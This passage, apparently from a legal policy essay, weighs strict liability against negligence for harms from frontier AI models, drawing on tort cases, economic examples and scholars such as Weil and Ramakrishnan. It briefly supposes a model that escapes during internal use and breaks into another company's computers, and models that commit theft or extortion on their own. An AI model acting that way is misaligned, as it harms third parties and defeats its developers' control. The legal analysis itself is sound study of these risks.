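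A defence based on the victim's carelessness is less useful for controlling how much a company exposes itself to risk. Suppose a water company could save $20,000 a year by connecting a remote pumping station to the internet. Even with good security, the connection would add $30,000 a year of expected damage from attacks that use AI. Under negligence, if the AI developer has been careful, the water company bears that damage, so it leaves the station offline. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the damage, so the water company would connect the station and society would be $10,000 a year worse off. A court could prevent this by treating the connection itself as careless, but it would then have to judge the water company's activity level.

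Even under strict liability, the company would still have other reasons to limit its exposure. It might not recover its lost revenue, and its managers would not want to explain to the public why the water supply had failed. The bilateral case is therefore a reason to keep a defence for careless victims, and perhaps to treat businesses with large computer systems differently from households. It does little to weaken the argument for strict liability to people who catch an engineered disease or lose their electricity.

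### Dividing the remaining loss

Each rule puts the whole residual loss on one party, either the injurer or the victim. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) examines dividing it between them. The idea dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that if nobody is at fault, there is no obvious reason to leave the loss with the victim or to shift all of it to the injurer.

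Economists used to object that sharing losses would make both sides less careful, since each would bear only part of the harm it failed to prevent. Later research found that this need not happen if the parties share losses only when both were careful. A careless party then risks bearing the whole loss, so each side still has a reason to meet the standard of care.

In the four-release example, suppose the developer paid half of the remaining harm, or $1.5 million per release. Its total cost would be $2.5 million per release, so it would make three releases, for a social gain of $8 million. That is better than negligence but worse than strict liability, because the victims in this example cannot reduce the risk. Sharing liability is more attractive when they can. Carbonara and colleagues find that it can be the best rule when the two sides are similarly able to avoid the risk, or when the law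 has competing aims. An AI developer and a large cloud-computing company might both be able to reduce the risk of a cyberattack, but a family exposed to a pandemic can do far less than the developer to avoid the harm.

Even liability for half the damage might not change behaviour. The water company would bear $15,000 of expected damage to save $20,000, so it would still connect the pumping station.

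The best way to allocate the loss may also depend on what the AI system does. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue would make the enterprise bear accident losses for some kinds of AI, through a scheme modelled on workers' compensation. For financial and legal AI, Logue prefers to rely mainly on existing duties of care and loyalty, with strict liability for failures to carry out instructions correctly.

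### Whether negligence reaches the decision to release a model

Shavell's argument assumes that courts applying negligence ignore the activity level, because they would struggle to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. But Shavell uses "activity level" to mean whatever courts leave out of the standard of reasonable care, and expects them to include an activity level in that standard when they can easily tell what it should be. Strict liability therefore has this advantage for AI only if courts in negligence cases would not examine the decision to develop or release a model.

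Weil thinks courts would not hold a careful developer liable for going ahead if no known precaution would have stopped the failure. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that courts look for a precaution the defendant should have taken, but some failures of AI models come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent".

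Ramakrishnan agrees that courts overlook some choices, such as a truck driver taking a longer route because it is prettier, but thinks releasing a dangerous model is different. The release could count as too much of an activity or as carelessness in the business of developing and releasing models, and Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural. The legal scholar Stephen Gilles pointed out in 1992 that many risky decisions can be described either way.

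Ramakrishnan also cites cases in which judges said that carrying on an activity at all could be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a weight-loss drug, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground struck a woman on the road outside. Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, wrote that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

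Ramakrishnan expects courts to be less forgiving of AI developers than of drivers. People generally accept the risks of driving, even on pointless trips, but they have not accepted the release of AI systems that nobody knows how to make safe. Under California's standard instructions, jurors would consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, not the economic distinction between care and activity. A developer that said it had no way to make a dangerous model safer would give the jury reason to ask why it released the model, and perhaps to award punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish).

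Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the company answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and taken reasonable steps to make it safe. But this is only weak evidence against Weil. If a court accepts that the developer took reasonable steps and does not ask whether it should have released the model at all, the victims still bear the residual risk. The early lawsuits also tend to involve chatbots that allegedly harmed their users, and the plaintiffs can point to ordinary failures such as rushed testing, so these cases do not show what a court would do if the testing had been the best anyone knew how to do.

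If Weil's claim is that negligence law can never condemn a release, the cases show that it is wrong, but they do not show that courts often condemn one. The injured woman in *Bolton v. Stone* lost because the House of Lords thought the chance of such an accident was very small. The test in *Lance* would be hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, since even a model that could help terrorists would have many harmless uses. Under the Restatement (Third), when a plaintiff claims that merely manufacturing a product was negligent, a court may consider wider social concerns in deciding whether to recognise a duty at all. Ramakrishnan concedes that courts sometimes dismiss claims of this kind because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms or other branches of government.

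Ramakrishnan does not count how often plaintiffs win on this ground. A court would probably condemn the release of a model that its developer knew was extremely dangerous and of little use. It is much less clear how a court would treat a valuable model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, which is the case that matters most for the choice between the two rules.

### Judging a release and charging for it

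Even if courts did examine every release, negligence would still differ from strict liability in who bears the harm. In the four-release example, a perfectly informed court would find the developer negligent if it released either the model worth $3 million or the one worth $2 million, since each has a full cost of $4 million. The developer would withhold both, and the social gain would be $9 million, as under strict liability. But nonusers would bear the $6 million of expected harm from the two releases that went ahead.

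To reach this result, the court would have to know what each release was worth and how dangerous it was. If it valued the $3 million release at $5 million, it would wrongly allow that release. If it estimated the remaining harm from the $7 million release at $7 million instead of $3 million, it would wrongly condemn that release, and society would lose $3 million. Under strict liability, the court would have to decide only whether the model caused the harm and how large the harm was, not what the release was worth.

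Negligence treats each decision as either acceptable or unacceptable, while under strict liability every increase in risk adds to the developer's expected costs. Suppose a court would consider it reasonable to release a certain model to a million customers. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing for the remaining risk, whether it serves 100,000 customers or a million. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm from serving each additional group of customers, so it has a reason to stop when the next group is not worth the added risk. To produce the same result through negligence, a court would have to decide the right number of customers. It would face similar questions about how long a developer should use a model internally and how many copies it should run.

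Even if courts controlled how much each company does, too many firms would still enter the industry if each could avoid paying for its residual risk. Shavell credits this point to the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. For example, a court might conclude that each of ten developers had behaved reasonably, even though the world would be better off with five.

So a narrower version of Weil's argument still holds. Negligence law could stop some releases that are clearly not worth their risks, but it would not charge developers for the risk of releases that courts consider reasonable. Whether the law should charge them for that risk depends on how closely their profits match the value of their work to everyone.

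### Competition between developers

The firms in Shavell's model compete with one another, but they all face the same liability rule. If every taxi firm is strictly liable, they all raise their fares, and none of them loses customers to a rival that can ignore the cost of accidents. Liable firms can lose customers if some rivals escape the rule, for example because they are based in countries whose courts will not enforce American judgments.

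A strictly liable developer would withhold the release worth $3 million. If nobody else releases a similar model, society avoids a loss of $1 million. If a rival beyond the reach of the courts releases an equivalent model with the same care, and earns the same $3 million, society loses the $1 million anyway. If the rival takes no care, the expected harm is $8 million and society loses $5 million, which is worse than if the first developer had released its model instead.

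But a rival may not respond immediately. Ramakrishnan cites a remark that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in April 2026 about the company's newest model, which had powerful hacking abilities. Clark expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, and open-source models from China to have these abilities within a year and a half. If he is right, one company's restraint could only delay the danger. But a delay can be useful if software companies use the time to find and fix the flaws that such models could exploit.

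Another AI model may add little to the total risk if several similar ones are already available. Criminals who already have three good hacking models gain little from a fourth, whereas Shavell's basic model assumes that doubling an activity doubles the expected harm. A strictly liable developer might still have to pay for every attack carried out with its model, so it might withhold a release that would add little risk. It could argue that it did not cause the harm, because the criminals would otherwise have used another model. But if every developer could escape liability with this argument, none would have to pay, and liability would no longer discourage them from adding to their combined risk.

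Racing can also make a release more valuable to the developer than it is to society. Suppose a release earns its developer $10 million, but $7 million of that is profit it takes from rivals by launching first. The release adds only $3 million of value to society and has a full cost of $4 million, so it should not happen. A strictly liable developer would still go ahead, because it would earn $10 million and pay $4 million. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm its model does to victims, but not for the profits its rivals lose.

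When a race leads a company to take too little care, negligence law may be enough to hold it liable. The complaint in *Raine* alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google's Gemini by one day, and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. If that is true, a court could find that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care without deciding whether it should have released the model at all. Strict liability would make more difference when a company tests its models as carefully as it can but still develops them too fast for anyone to understand their risks.

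Neither rule makes a developer liable for putting pressure on its rivals. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese labs learn enough from them to move closer to the frontier. To stay ahead, OpenAI rushes to release a system, which causes harm. OpenAI might be liable, but Meta would not be, because its role is too indirect. Weil therefore accepts that liability alone cannot stop a race, and suggests direct regulation of open-source releases, exemptions from antitrust law and international coordination. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's tort judgments would help, though Weil doubts that it is feasible. Without one, American courts could still collect damages from a foreign developer with property in the United States, but they would have little power over one that only put its model online for anyone to download.

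## Proving fault, and the incentive to find better precautions

In Shavell's model, strict liability and negligence lead to the same level of care, but only because the model assumes that courts know the right standard of care and can tell whether an injurer met it. Neither assumption is safe for frontier AI, so strict liability might affect how careful developers are as well as how much AI they develop.

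### Precautions that courts miss

Courts often conclude that a defendant who fell short of industry standards took too few precautions, as Jacob and Shapira (2022) explain in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*. Comparing a company with its peers works well in a trade that has spent decades learning what prevents accidents. In a new field, all the developers may be neglecting the same precaution, and the comparison will not reveal it.

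A court can find a whole industry careless, but only if someone explains what the industry should have done. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a plaintiff would have to identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury, and expects this to be extremely difficult. The developers employ most of the people who could help. Ramakrishnan, who defends the negligence standard, concedes that plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses. Former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the leading independent organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities, and many of these founders probably still have a financial stake in their old companies. The organisations also need the developers' cooperation to get access to models.

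Take one release from the four-release example, in which reasonable care costs $1 million and cuts the expected harm from $8 million to $3 million. Suppose staff have to review thousands of transcripts from the model's safety tests, and the company's records will look the same whether they skim the transcripts or read them closely. Close reading would cost another $200,000 and prevent $1 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. But if the staff only skimmed, a plaintiff could not prove it.

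The developer could also spend $2 million on research into a better way to monitor its models, with a one-in-four chance of success. A successful method would cost almost nothing to run and would prevent $2 million of harm on each of ten later releases, so on average the project would prevent $5 million of harm. A court is unlikely to call the developer careless for lacking a method that nobody has invented.

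| Precaution ($ million) | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Developer's gain under negligence | Developer's gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close reading | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Research | 2 | 5 | −2 | 3 |

Under negligence, the developer loses money on both precautions because it would not have had to pay for the harm they prevent. Under strict liability, it gains from any precaution that cuts its expected payouts by more than the precaution costs, even if courts don't know the precaution exists.

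Under negligence, a discovery can make the developer worse off. If the new method cost $500,000 per release to run, courts might start to require it, and the developer would spend another $5 million over ten releases without saving anything in damages. It might recover some of this by selling the method to rivals, who would then need it too. Strict liability does not fully reward research either. If the developer publishes its method, other companies' models will also do less harm, but those companies will keep the savings in damages.

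Negligence gives developers some reason to go beyond common practice. A developer that cannot predict what precautions a court will require may take extra ones, because falling slightly short could make it liable for the whole loss. Courts can also learn a good deal from a company's files. Ramakrishnan notes that in lawsuits over car design, courts consider the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the car's overall fatality rate. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts can often judge whether a company behaved reasonably without knowing how its AI system reached a decision. This is a good answer to the complaint that AI models are too opaque for negligence law, but it helps less with the immaturity of safety methods, because a company's files will not mention a precaution that nobody there thought of.

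### Linking the breach to the injury

A plaintiff who proves breach must also prove that the breach, and not just the model, caused the injury. Suppose a developer releases a model without running a standard safety test, and the model gives a user advice that injures a bystander. The release caused the injury, but the breach was skipping the test. Weil argues, in a passage Ramakrishnan discusses, that the plaintiff would have to show that the test would have changed the outcome, for example by leading the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard. An expert might be able to run the test on the same model later, but the result wouldn't establish what the company would have done, and its managers may insist that they would have released the model anyway.

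The plaintiff must also show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. In *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, Simons imagines a doctor whose late diagnosis raises a cancer patient's risk of death from 30% to 45%. Out of 100 such patients, 45 die, and 15 of those would have lived if the doctor had been careful. The chance that the delay caused any one patient's death is therefore only one in three, so the family cannot meet the usual standard of proof.

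The same arithmetic can remove a developer's reason to run a test. Suppose the skipped test would have cost $1 million and cut the expected harm from $9 million to $6 million. The Hand formula clearly requires the developer to run it. But each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that the test would have saved them, so every claim fails, and the developer saves $1 million by skipping it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm with or without the test, so running it reduces its expected damages by $3 million.

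A court could instead make the careless developer pay a third of each victim's loss. The developer would then be liable for a third of the $9 million, and would save money by running the test. Some courts do something similar for patients. In a 1983 case that Abraham (2013) cites in *Self-Proving Causation*, Washington's Supreme Court allowed a claim for a lost chance of survival.

### Inferring breach from a malfunction

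Ramakrishnan proposes to ease the first burden, proving breach, by adapting an old rule about accidents called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". If a train derails, a jury may infer that the railway was negligent, because trains do not ordinarily derail without negligence. The railway can still defend itself, for instance by proving that someone sabotaged the track moments earlier.

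Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of breach. Ramakrishnan suggests defining such behaviour either as conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or as conduct that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. In the milder version, the jury may infer breach but does not have to. In the stronger version, the developer loses on breach unless it proves that it took reasonable care.

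The doctrine would apply even to a model that its developer never sold, such as one that escaped during internal use and broke into another company's computers. It would also make lawsuits cheaper, because victims would not have to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan expects most victims of an egregious malfunction to find evidence of negligence eventually, but the cost of looking for it lowers their expected settlement and may deter them from suing.

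A malfunction is the most convincing evidence of carelessness when reasonable care would almost always have prevented it. If a chatbot urges a teenager to commit suicide, the developer has probably neglected an obvious safeguard. But if Weil is right that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, careful developers' systems will also malfunction seriously, and a malfunction will be weaker evidence of carelessness. A jury that inferred breach every time would in effect be applying strict liability, while one that accepted the developer's evidence of care would leave the victim to bear the loss.

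### The overdose case

On the second burden, Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules on causation when those rules would defeat a whole class of people with plausible claims. A famous example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). Federal medical staff had negligently prescribed a woman double the maximum dose of the drug Danocrine. She took it for a month, developed a rare disease of the blood vessels in the lungs, and died of it. Her husband had to prove both that the drug caused the disease and that the excessive dose did, since prescribing a normal dose would not have been negligent. So few people had taken that much Danocrine that no study could settle whether the excess had caused her disease.

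The husband won, and the appeal court upheld the award. Judge Guido Calabresi, whose work with Melamed came up earlier, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. Exceeding the approved dose is negligent because it makes harmful side effects more likely, and this patient suffered a harmful side effect. The defendant can answer with evidence. In an older case Calabresi cites, about a night-time collision in which one vehicle had no lights, the side at fault could have tried to show that a full moon or bright street lamps made the missing lights irrelevant.

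The same reasoning applies to a skipped safety test. Developers run these tests to avoid releasing dangerous models. If a developer skips a test and its model then does what the test is designed to detect, a jury could infer that skipping it caused the harm.

Another case that Abraham discusses may be an even closer match. A California hotel negligently failed to provide a lifeguard, who might have been able to testify about what caused the harm. Because this had deprived the plaintiffs of a witness, the state's Supreme Court made the hotel disprove causation. A developer that skips a test likewise deprives its victims of the result.

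Abraham reads *Zuchowicz* more cautiously, as probably allowing a jury to infer causation without shifting the burden of proof to the defendant. Abraham would most readily allow the inference when the plaintiff cannot prove causation in the usual way and no other cause is a serious candidate. It also matters whether the plaintiff's generalisation fits the case. Calabresi reasoned from overdoses in general, though nobody had previously linked Danocrine to this disease. Abraham suspects that the result depended on one expert who testified, when pressed, that the overdose was responsible. If criminals plan an attack with several AI models, published manuals and help from a corrupt employee, one developer's skipped test will be only one of many possible causes.

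### Harms these doctrines would miss

Even if every state adopted both doctrines, the victims of a careful developer would still bear their own losses. The *Zuchowicz* rule applies only to negligent defendants, and a developer can defeat the malfunction doctrine with convincing evidence of care. That evidence need not be accurate. The developer whose staff skimmed the transcripts could still produce records of a complete review.

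The malfunction doctrine would also do little for many victims of misuse. Suppose a user asks a model to find weaknesses in a computer network, falsely claims to own the network, and uses the answer to attack a hospital. Helping people test their own networks is useful, so the model's behaviour gives a jury little reason to infer that the developer was careless. Similarly, if thieves steal a model's weights and remove its safeguards, the model's later behaviour is no evidence of how well the developer protected the weights, so victims would need other evidence of poor security.

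Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to prove breach in any of these cases, but they would still have to prove that the model contributed to the harm. If the hospital's attacker would have found the same weaknesses without the model, the developer did not cause the attack under either negligence or strict liability.

### What lawsuits reveal

The need to prove fault also has a public benefit. Lawyers who allege negligence demand internal documents and question employees under oath about what the company knew and what it could have done differently. Under strict liability, they mainly have to prove that the company's activity caused the harm. Jacob and Shapira argue that customers, employees and regulators therefore learn more from negligence lawsuits about which companies are dangerous, and that companies take more care because they fear the exposure.

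Jacob and Shapira point out that in the 1990s doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability for medical accidents. Insurance covered most of the damages, but it could not protect a doctor's reputation. They also describe how the *Chicago Tribune* exposed defective cribs and car seats using documents and testimony from parents' lawsuits. The manufacturers had settled those cases, so no court had found them negligent, but the evidence was still damaging to their reputations.

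Jacob and Shapira favour negligence for some dangerous new technologies, such as self-driving cars, for which strict liability is more often proposed. They argue that when an activity is known to be dangerous, buyers learn little about a company from an accident alone. They also need to know whether a better company would have avoided it.

Jacob and Shapira's argument is weaker for nonusers. They accept that the information matters less where potential victims cannot use it to avoid the injurer, and the victims of a pandemic could not have avoided the developer whose model helped someone start it. Legislators could still respond to what a trial revealed about a company, and customers could leave it, though they might care more about a model's price and abilities than about its danger to strangers.

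Fluet and Mungan (2025), in *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*, find that verdicts about fault inform the public better than strict liability verdicts only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is good enough. Otherwise, the inquiry into fault adds noise. If courts cannot tell good AI safety practice from bad, a verdict clearing a developer could reassure people who ought to be worried. Even so, they conclude that reputational penalties weaken the case for strict liability in the typical situation, where defendants are not usually found liable.

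Under strict liability, plaintiffs who want punitive damages would still look for evidence that a company knew of a danger and ignored it. Official investigations can also uncover such information. In Jacob and Shapira's main example, a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on autopilot, the press first blamed Tesla's system, and a federal regulator's investigation cleared it seven months later. Jacob and Shapira argue that regulators lack the resources to investigate every accident. But a catastrophe would almost certainly lead to an official investigation whatever the liability rule, so negligence's advantage is probably greatest for smaller accidents and near misses that officials would overlook.

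### Reasons not to know

A company has a reason to put less in its files if it expects lawyers to read them. If a test reveals a danger, the results may help plaintiffs prove that the model caused their injuries. They may also prove that the company knew about the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan expects both rules to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

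Whether strict liability or negligence discourages testing more depends on what the test is for. Under strict liability, a developer that uses the results to fix a dangerous flaw will pay less in damages than if it had left the flaw alone, even if no court would have required the fix. But the developer can also pay less by making the harm harder to trace, and strict liability rewards that as much as preventing the harm.

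Ramakrishnan illustrates this with the choice between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model on the developer's own computers. When the developer keeps the model, users send it requests over the internet, and the developer can log them. Those logs may prove that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If the criminal has downloaded the weights instead, the victims may never learn which model was involved.

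The following figures are invented, and assume that a court would consider logged access reasonable but the release of the weights negligent.

| | Logged access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10 million | $20 million |
| Share that victims can trace to the model | 80% | 10% |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $8 million | $2 million |
| Expected damages under negligence | $0 | $2 million |

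The developer saves $6 million in damages under strict liability by choosing the release that does twice as much harm, whereas under negligence it saves $2 million by choosing logged access.

The comparison depends on the assumptions. If a court considered both kinds of release reasonable, a negligence rule would give the developer no reason to prefer the safer one. If investigators could trace 60% of the harm from open weights, perhaps by seizing attackers' computers, strict liability would cost the developer $12 million for open weights and $8 million for logged access. So Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest for models whose use leaves few traces and whose release a court would find unreasonable.

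Ramakrishnan adds that courts tend to be lenient about causation when they have strong evidence that the defendant was negligent, as in *Zuchowicz*. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to produce such evidence, so judges might dismiss more cases for lack of proof that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan describes this as speculative, and plaintiffs could guard against it by presenting evidence of negligence anyway.

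### Disclosure duties

Lawmakers can require developers to provide information instead of relying on lawsuits to bring it out. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both do this. As Ramakrishnan describes them, they require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse, and report incidents. They also cover models that commit serious crimes on their own, such as theft or extortion.

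These duties could help plaintiffs under a negligence rule. If one developer discloses a precaution that another lacks, a plaintiff can argue that the second developer should have taken it too. A company that ignored its own published framework would have trouble convincing a jury that it was careful. Incident reports could alert people to failures they would otherwise never have heard about. Under either rule, the reports could also help victims connect a model to their injuries.

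A developer's safety framework describes what the company plans to do, but a court may still be unable to tell how thoroughly its staff carried out the plan. Developers may also promise less if they expect plaintiffs to hold them to their promises. A company can report only the incidents it notices and the results of tests it runs, and a duty to report what it finds may give it another reason not to look.

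Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind. These penalties would make it riskier to avoid testing, but they would apply only after a victim had won, so they would have little effect on a developer whose model nobody could connect to the harm.

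Ramakrishnan therefore thinks the law must also require developers to investigate their risks, and give independent inspectors power to check that they do. Inspectors could see test results before anyone was hurt, and could require a developer to keep logs of how customers use its models. But those logs would not cover what people do with model weights they have already downloaded. To remove the advantage that strict liability gives to untraceable releases, lawmakers would have to restrict those releases directly or make developers prove that their models were not involved.

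## Which activities the law already treats this way, and whether AI fits

American courts already impose strict liability for a small class of activities called "abnormally dangerous" (formerly "ultrahazardous"). If frontier AI belongs in this class, its victims could recover damages without proving negligence, and no legislature would have to act first.

### From a burst reservoir to the modern test

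The class grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which John Rylands's reservoir flooded his neighbour Thomas Fletcher's coal mines. Justice Blackburn, in a passage Shavell quotes, held that anyone who brings onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at their own peril. The House of Lords agreed. English courts apply the rule only to "non-natural" uses of land, which they interpret mainly as uses that create an unusually high risk.

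American courts split over the rule. Massachusetts adopted it almost at once, but courts in New York, New Jersey, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania rejected it in the 1870s and 1880s. A New York court refused to apply strict liability to a steam boiler explosion, writing, "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads." By the early 1900s most states had accepted some form of the rule. Their courts applied it to blasting, stored nitroglycerine, a leaking cesspool and ice that fell from a hotel's observation tower.

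Blasting became the standard example. In some states, Simons notes, it is the only activity that courts have placed in the class.

The American Law Institute has written three versions of the test in its Restatements.

| | First (1938) | Second (1977) | Third (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk despite care | Required | Three of six factors | Required |
| Not in common usage | Required | One factor | Required |
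| Unsuitable location | No separate role | One factor | No separate role |
| Low value to the community | No separate role | One factor | No direct role |

Under Section 520 of the Second Restatement, the court weighs six factors together: how high the risk is, how likely it is that any harm will be great, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how uncommon the activity is, how badly it suits its location, and how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

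Section 20 of the Third Restatement has only two requirements. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

Under the Second Restatement, but not the Third, an AI developer could argue that the benefits of its models to medicine and science outweigh their dangers. Under the Third, as Simons explains, an activity's value can help show that carrying it on was not negligent, but it does not directly affect whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. Blasting is abnormally dangerous even though builders and miners depend on it. Value still has an indirect influence, because common activities tend to be valuable.

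Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, thinks the drafters were right to drop the value factor, because a court that weighs an activity's benefits against its dangers is already deciding whether the activity is negligent. If courts can do this well, they can rely on negligence, and if they do it badly, they will apply the value factor badly too.

### A chemical spill near Chicago

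*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) is standard reading in American torts courses. In January 1979, a tank car carrying acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic chemical, began leaking in the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad's switching yard south of Chicago. American Cyanamid had made the chemical in Louisiana, leased and filled the car, and handed it to another railway to take north. About 4,000 gallons escaped and some 3,000 residents had to leave their homes, though nobody was injured. The state ordered the Indiana Harbor Belt to clean up the site, which cost just under $1 million. The railroad sued Cyanamid for the money in both negligence and strict liability.

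The trial judge decided that shipping acrylonitrile in bulk through a residential area was abnormally dangerous. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, first considered whether care could have prevented the accident, because he saw no reason to abandon negligence where it works. The chemical spilled because somebody had been careless, not because it had eaten through the tank. If companies maintain their tank cars properly, he wrote, the danger of a spill is "negligible".

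Posner's example of an activity that does deserve strict liability was early ballooning. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden, and the crowd that ran to help trampled the crop. Posner reasoned that more care would not have prevented this because "the technology of care in ballooning was insufficiently developed". Strict liability would still give balloonists a reason to fly less often or outside the city.

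Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, which would put frontier developers in the same position as the balloonist. But if investigators trace an AI failure to a mistake the developer knew how to avoid, the case looks more like that of the leaking tank car, and a court following Posner would require the victim to prove negligence.

Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argues in Tech Policy Press for treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous, and calls the OpenAI breaches of July 2026 "a perfect example". But Porcaro also writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Those facts would help a plaintiff prove negligence, and they reveal little about what would have happened if OpenAI had been careful.

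However, a mistake that looks fixable afterwards was not necessarily avoidable at the time. After most accidents, engineers can name a change that would have prevented the harm. Railway companies, by contrast, already knew how to maintain a tank car in 1979. If a developer could have discovered a flaw only through the accident itself, a careful developer would have had the same accident, and the harm is part of the residual risk. Courts should also consider the pattern of failures, because if new kinds keep appearing faster than developers learn to prevent them, the activity as a whole may be very dangerous even though each failure has a simple explanation.

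Sykes agrees with the result in the case but not with the reasoning. He notes that when the case went back to the trial court, the court refused to grant the railroad judgment on its negligence claim. Cyanamid had offered evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. Several companies had handled it, so even if one of them must have been careless, the railroad might never prove which. Victims of AI could face the same difficulty if one company trains a model, a second adapts it, a third runs it on its servers and a fourth connects it to a power station. They might be unable to prove negligence even if somebody could easily have prevented the failure.

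Sykes also denies that a large residual risk is enough to justify strict liability, because victims may be better placed than injurers to change their behaviour, as in Shavell's bilateral case. Posner suggested that the mistake near Chicago might have been building homes beside a switching yard. The objection is weaker for an engineered pandemic, and Sykes acknowledges that it is weak for the balloon flight, because the remote chance of a stray balloon would not stop anyone from growing vegetables in New York.

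Sykes would have decided the case on the ground that the railroad had accepted the risk. The railroad knew what the car contained, charged for handling it, and was itself moving dangerous chemicals through a city. On this view, the case has little bearing on nonusers. Residents driven from home by the leak had accepted no payment for the danger, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have accepted any either.

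### The exemption for common activities

The common-usage requirement excludes common activities from strict liability, however dangerous they are. In the United States in 2015, motor vehicles killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists, but driving is common, so the victims of careful drivers recover nothing. American courts have also found crop irrigation, pesticide spraying, firework displays and the transport of hazardous substances to be common, though some of these decisions conflict with others.

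Shavell argues that it is a mistake to limit strict liability to uncommon activities. Strict liability's effect on a blasting firm's safety depends on the firm and the people near its work. If it would lead the firm to train its crew better, it would do so whether the firm was the only one in the state or one of a thousand. The limit also excludes common activities, where strict liability could prevent the most accidents. If a pet snake were as dangerous to the neighbours as a car is to cyclists, society would do better to exempt the few snake owners from strict liability than the millions of drivers.

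The requirement that an activity be uncommon also has little historical support. Shavell examined 163 American cases on strict liability decided up to 1938, and none of the opinions stated such a rule. The advisers to the First Restatement seem to have devised it, perhaps as an easy way to limit strict liability. Blackburn's examples in the *Rylands* litigation included straying cattle and an overflowing privy, neither unusual in Victorian England. Shavell also found no equivalent in the law of any other country he checked. In France, strict liability has covered driving since a 1930 decision about a delivery truck that hit a girl.

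The best defence of the requirement that an activity be uncommon is that commonness is a rough guide to other things that matter. When most people take part in an activity, they tend to endanger one another about equally and to share its benefits. The Third Restatement gives both reasons, and adds that the public accepts familiar risks more readily than new ones. People also learn to watch out for familiar dangers. A judge can usually tell more easily whether an activity is common than whether its risks are mutual.

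Simons finds the guide unreliable, as the earlier examples of pedestrians and blasting suggest. Public attitudes deserve some weight, but judges still have to ask whether good reasons support them.

Even where risks are mutual, everyone may be better off under strict liability. Shavell imagines identical farmers who burn off their fields, and whose fires sometimes spread to a neighbour's land. Each could take a precaution that costs $100 a year and prevents $500 of losses, but a court could not tell whether a farmer had taken it. Under negligence, the farmers skip the precaution and each loses $500 a year on average. Under strict liability, each spends $100 and the fires stop spreading, which leaves every farmer $400 a year better off.

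So the requirement is easiest to defend as a cautious limit on what judges may do without legislation, but it is a poor reason for a legislature to exempt a dangerous activity whose victims take no part in it.

### Training a model and using one

Whether AI is in common usage depends on which activity a court considers. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models. The trial judge in the Chicago case counted how many people ship acrylonitrile, not how often companies ship it. By that measure, training a frontier model is plainly uncommon. Weil reaches the same conclusion about training and deploying frontier models, because both require enormous computing resources.

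A developer could reply that courts sometimes treat an activity as common even though only one company does it. Under the Third Restatement, supplying gas through underground mains is in common usage because the pipes reach most buildings and so connect most people to the activity. Chatbots also reach a large share of households. Simons worries that this idea of connection can be stretched too easily, and suspects that the benefit to customers is what really matters.

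The comparison with gas works best for a model that a company offers to the public. It does not fit a model that a developer is still training or uses only for its own research, since the public has no connection with it. It also fits badly if a released model has an unusual capability, such as designing new pathogens, that ordinary customers never use, because the danger from gas comes from the same pipes that serve its customers.

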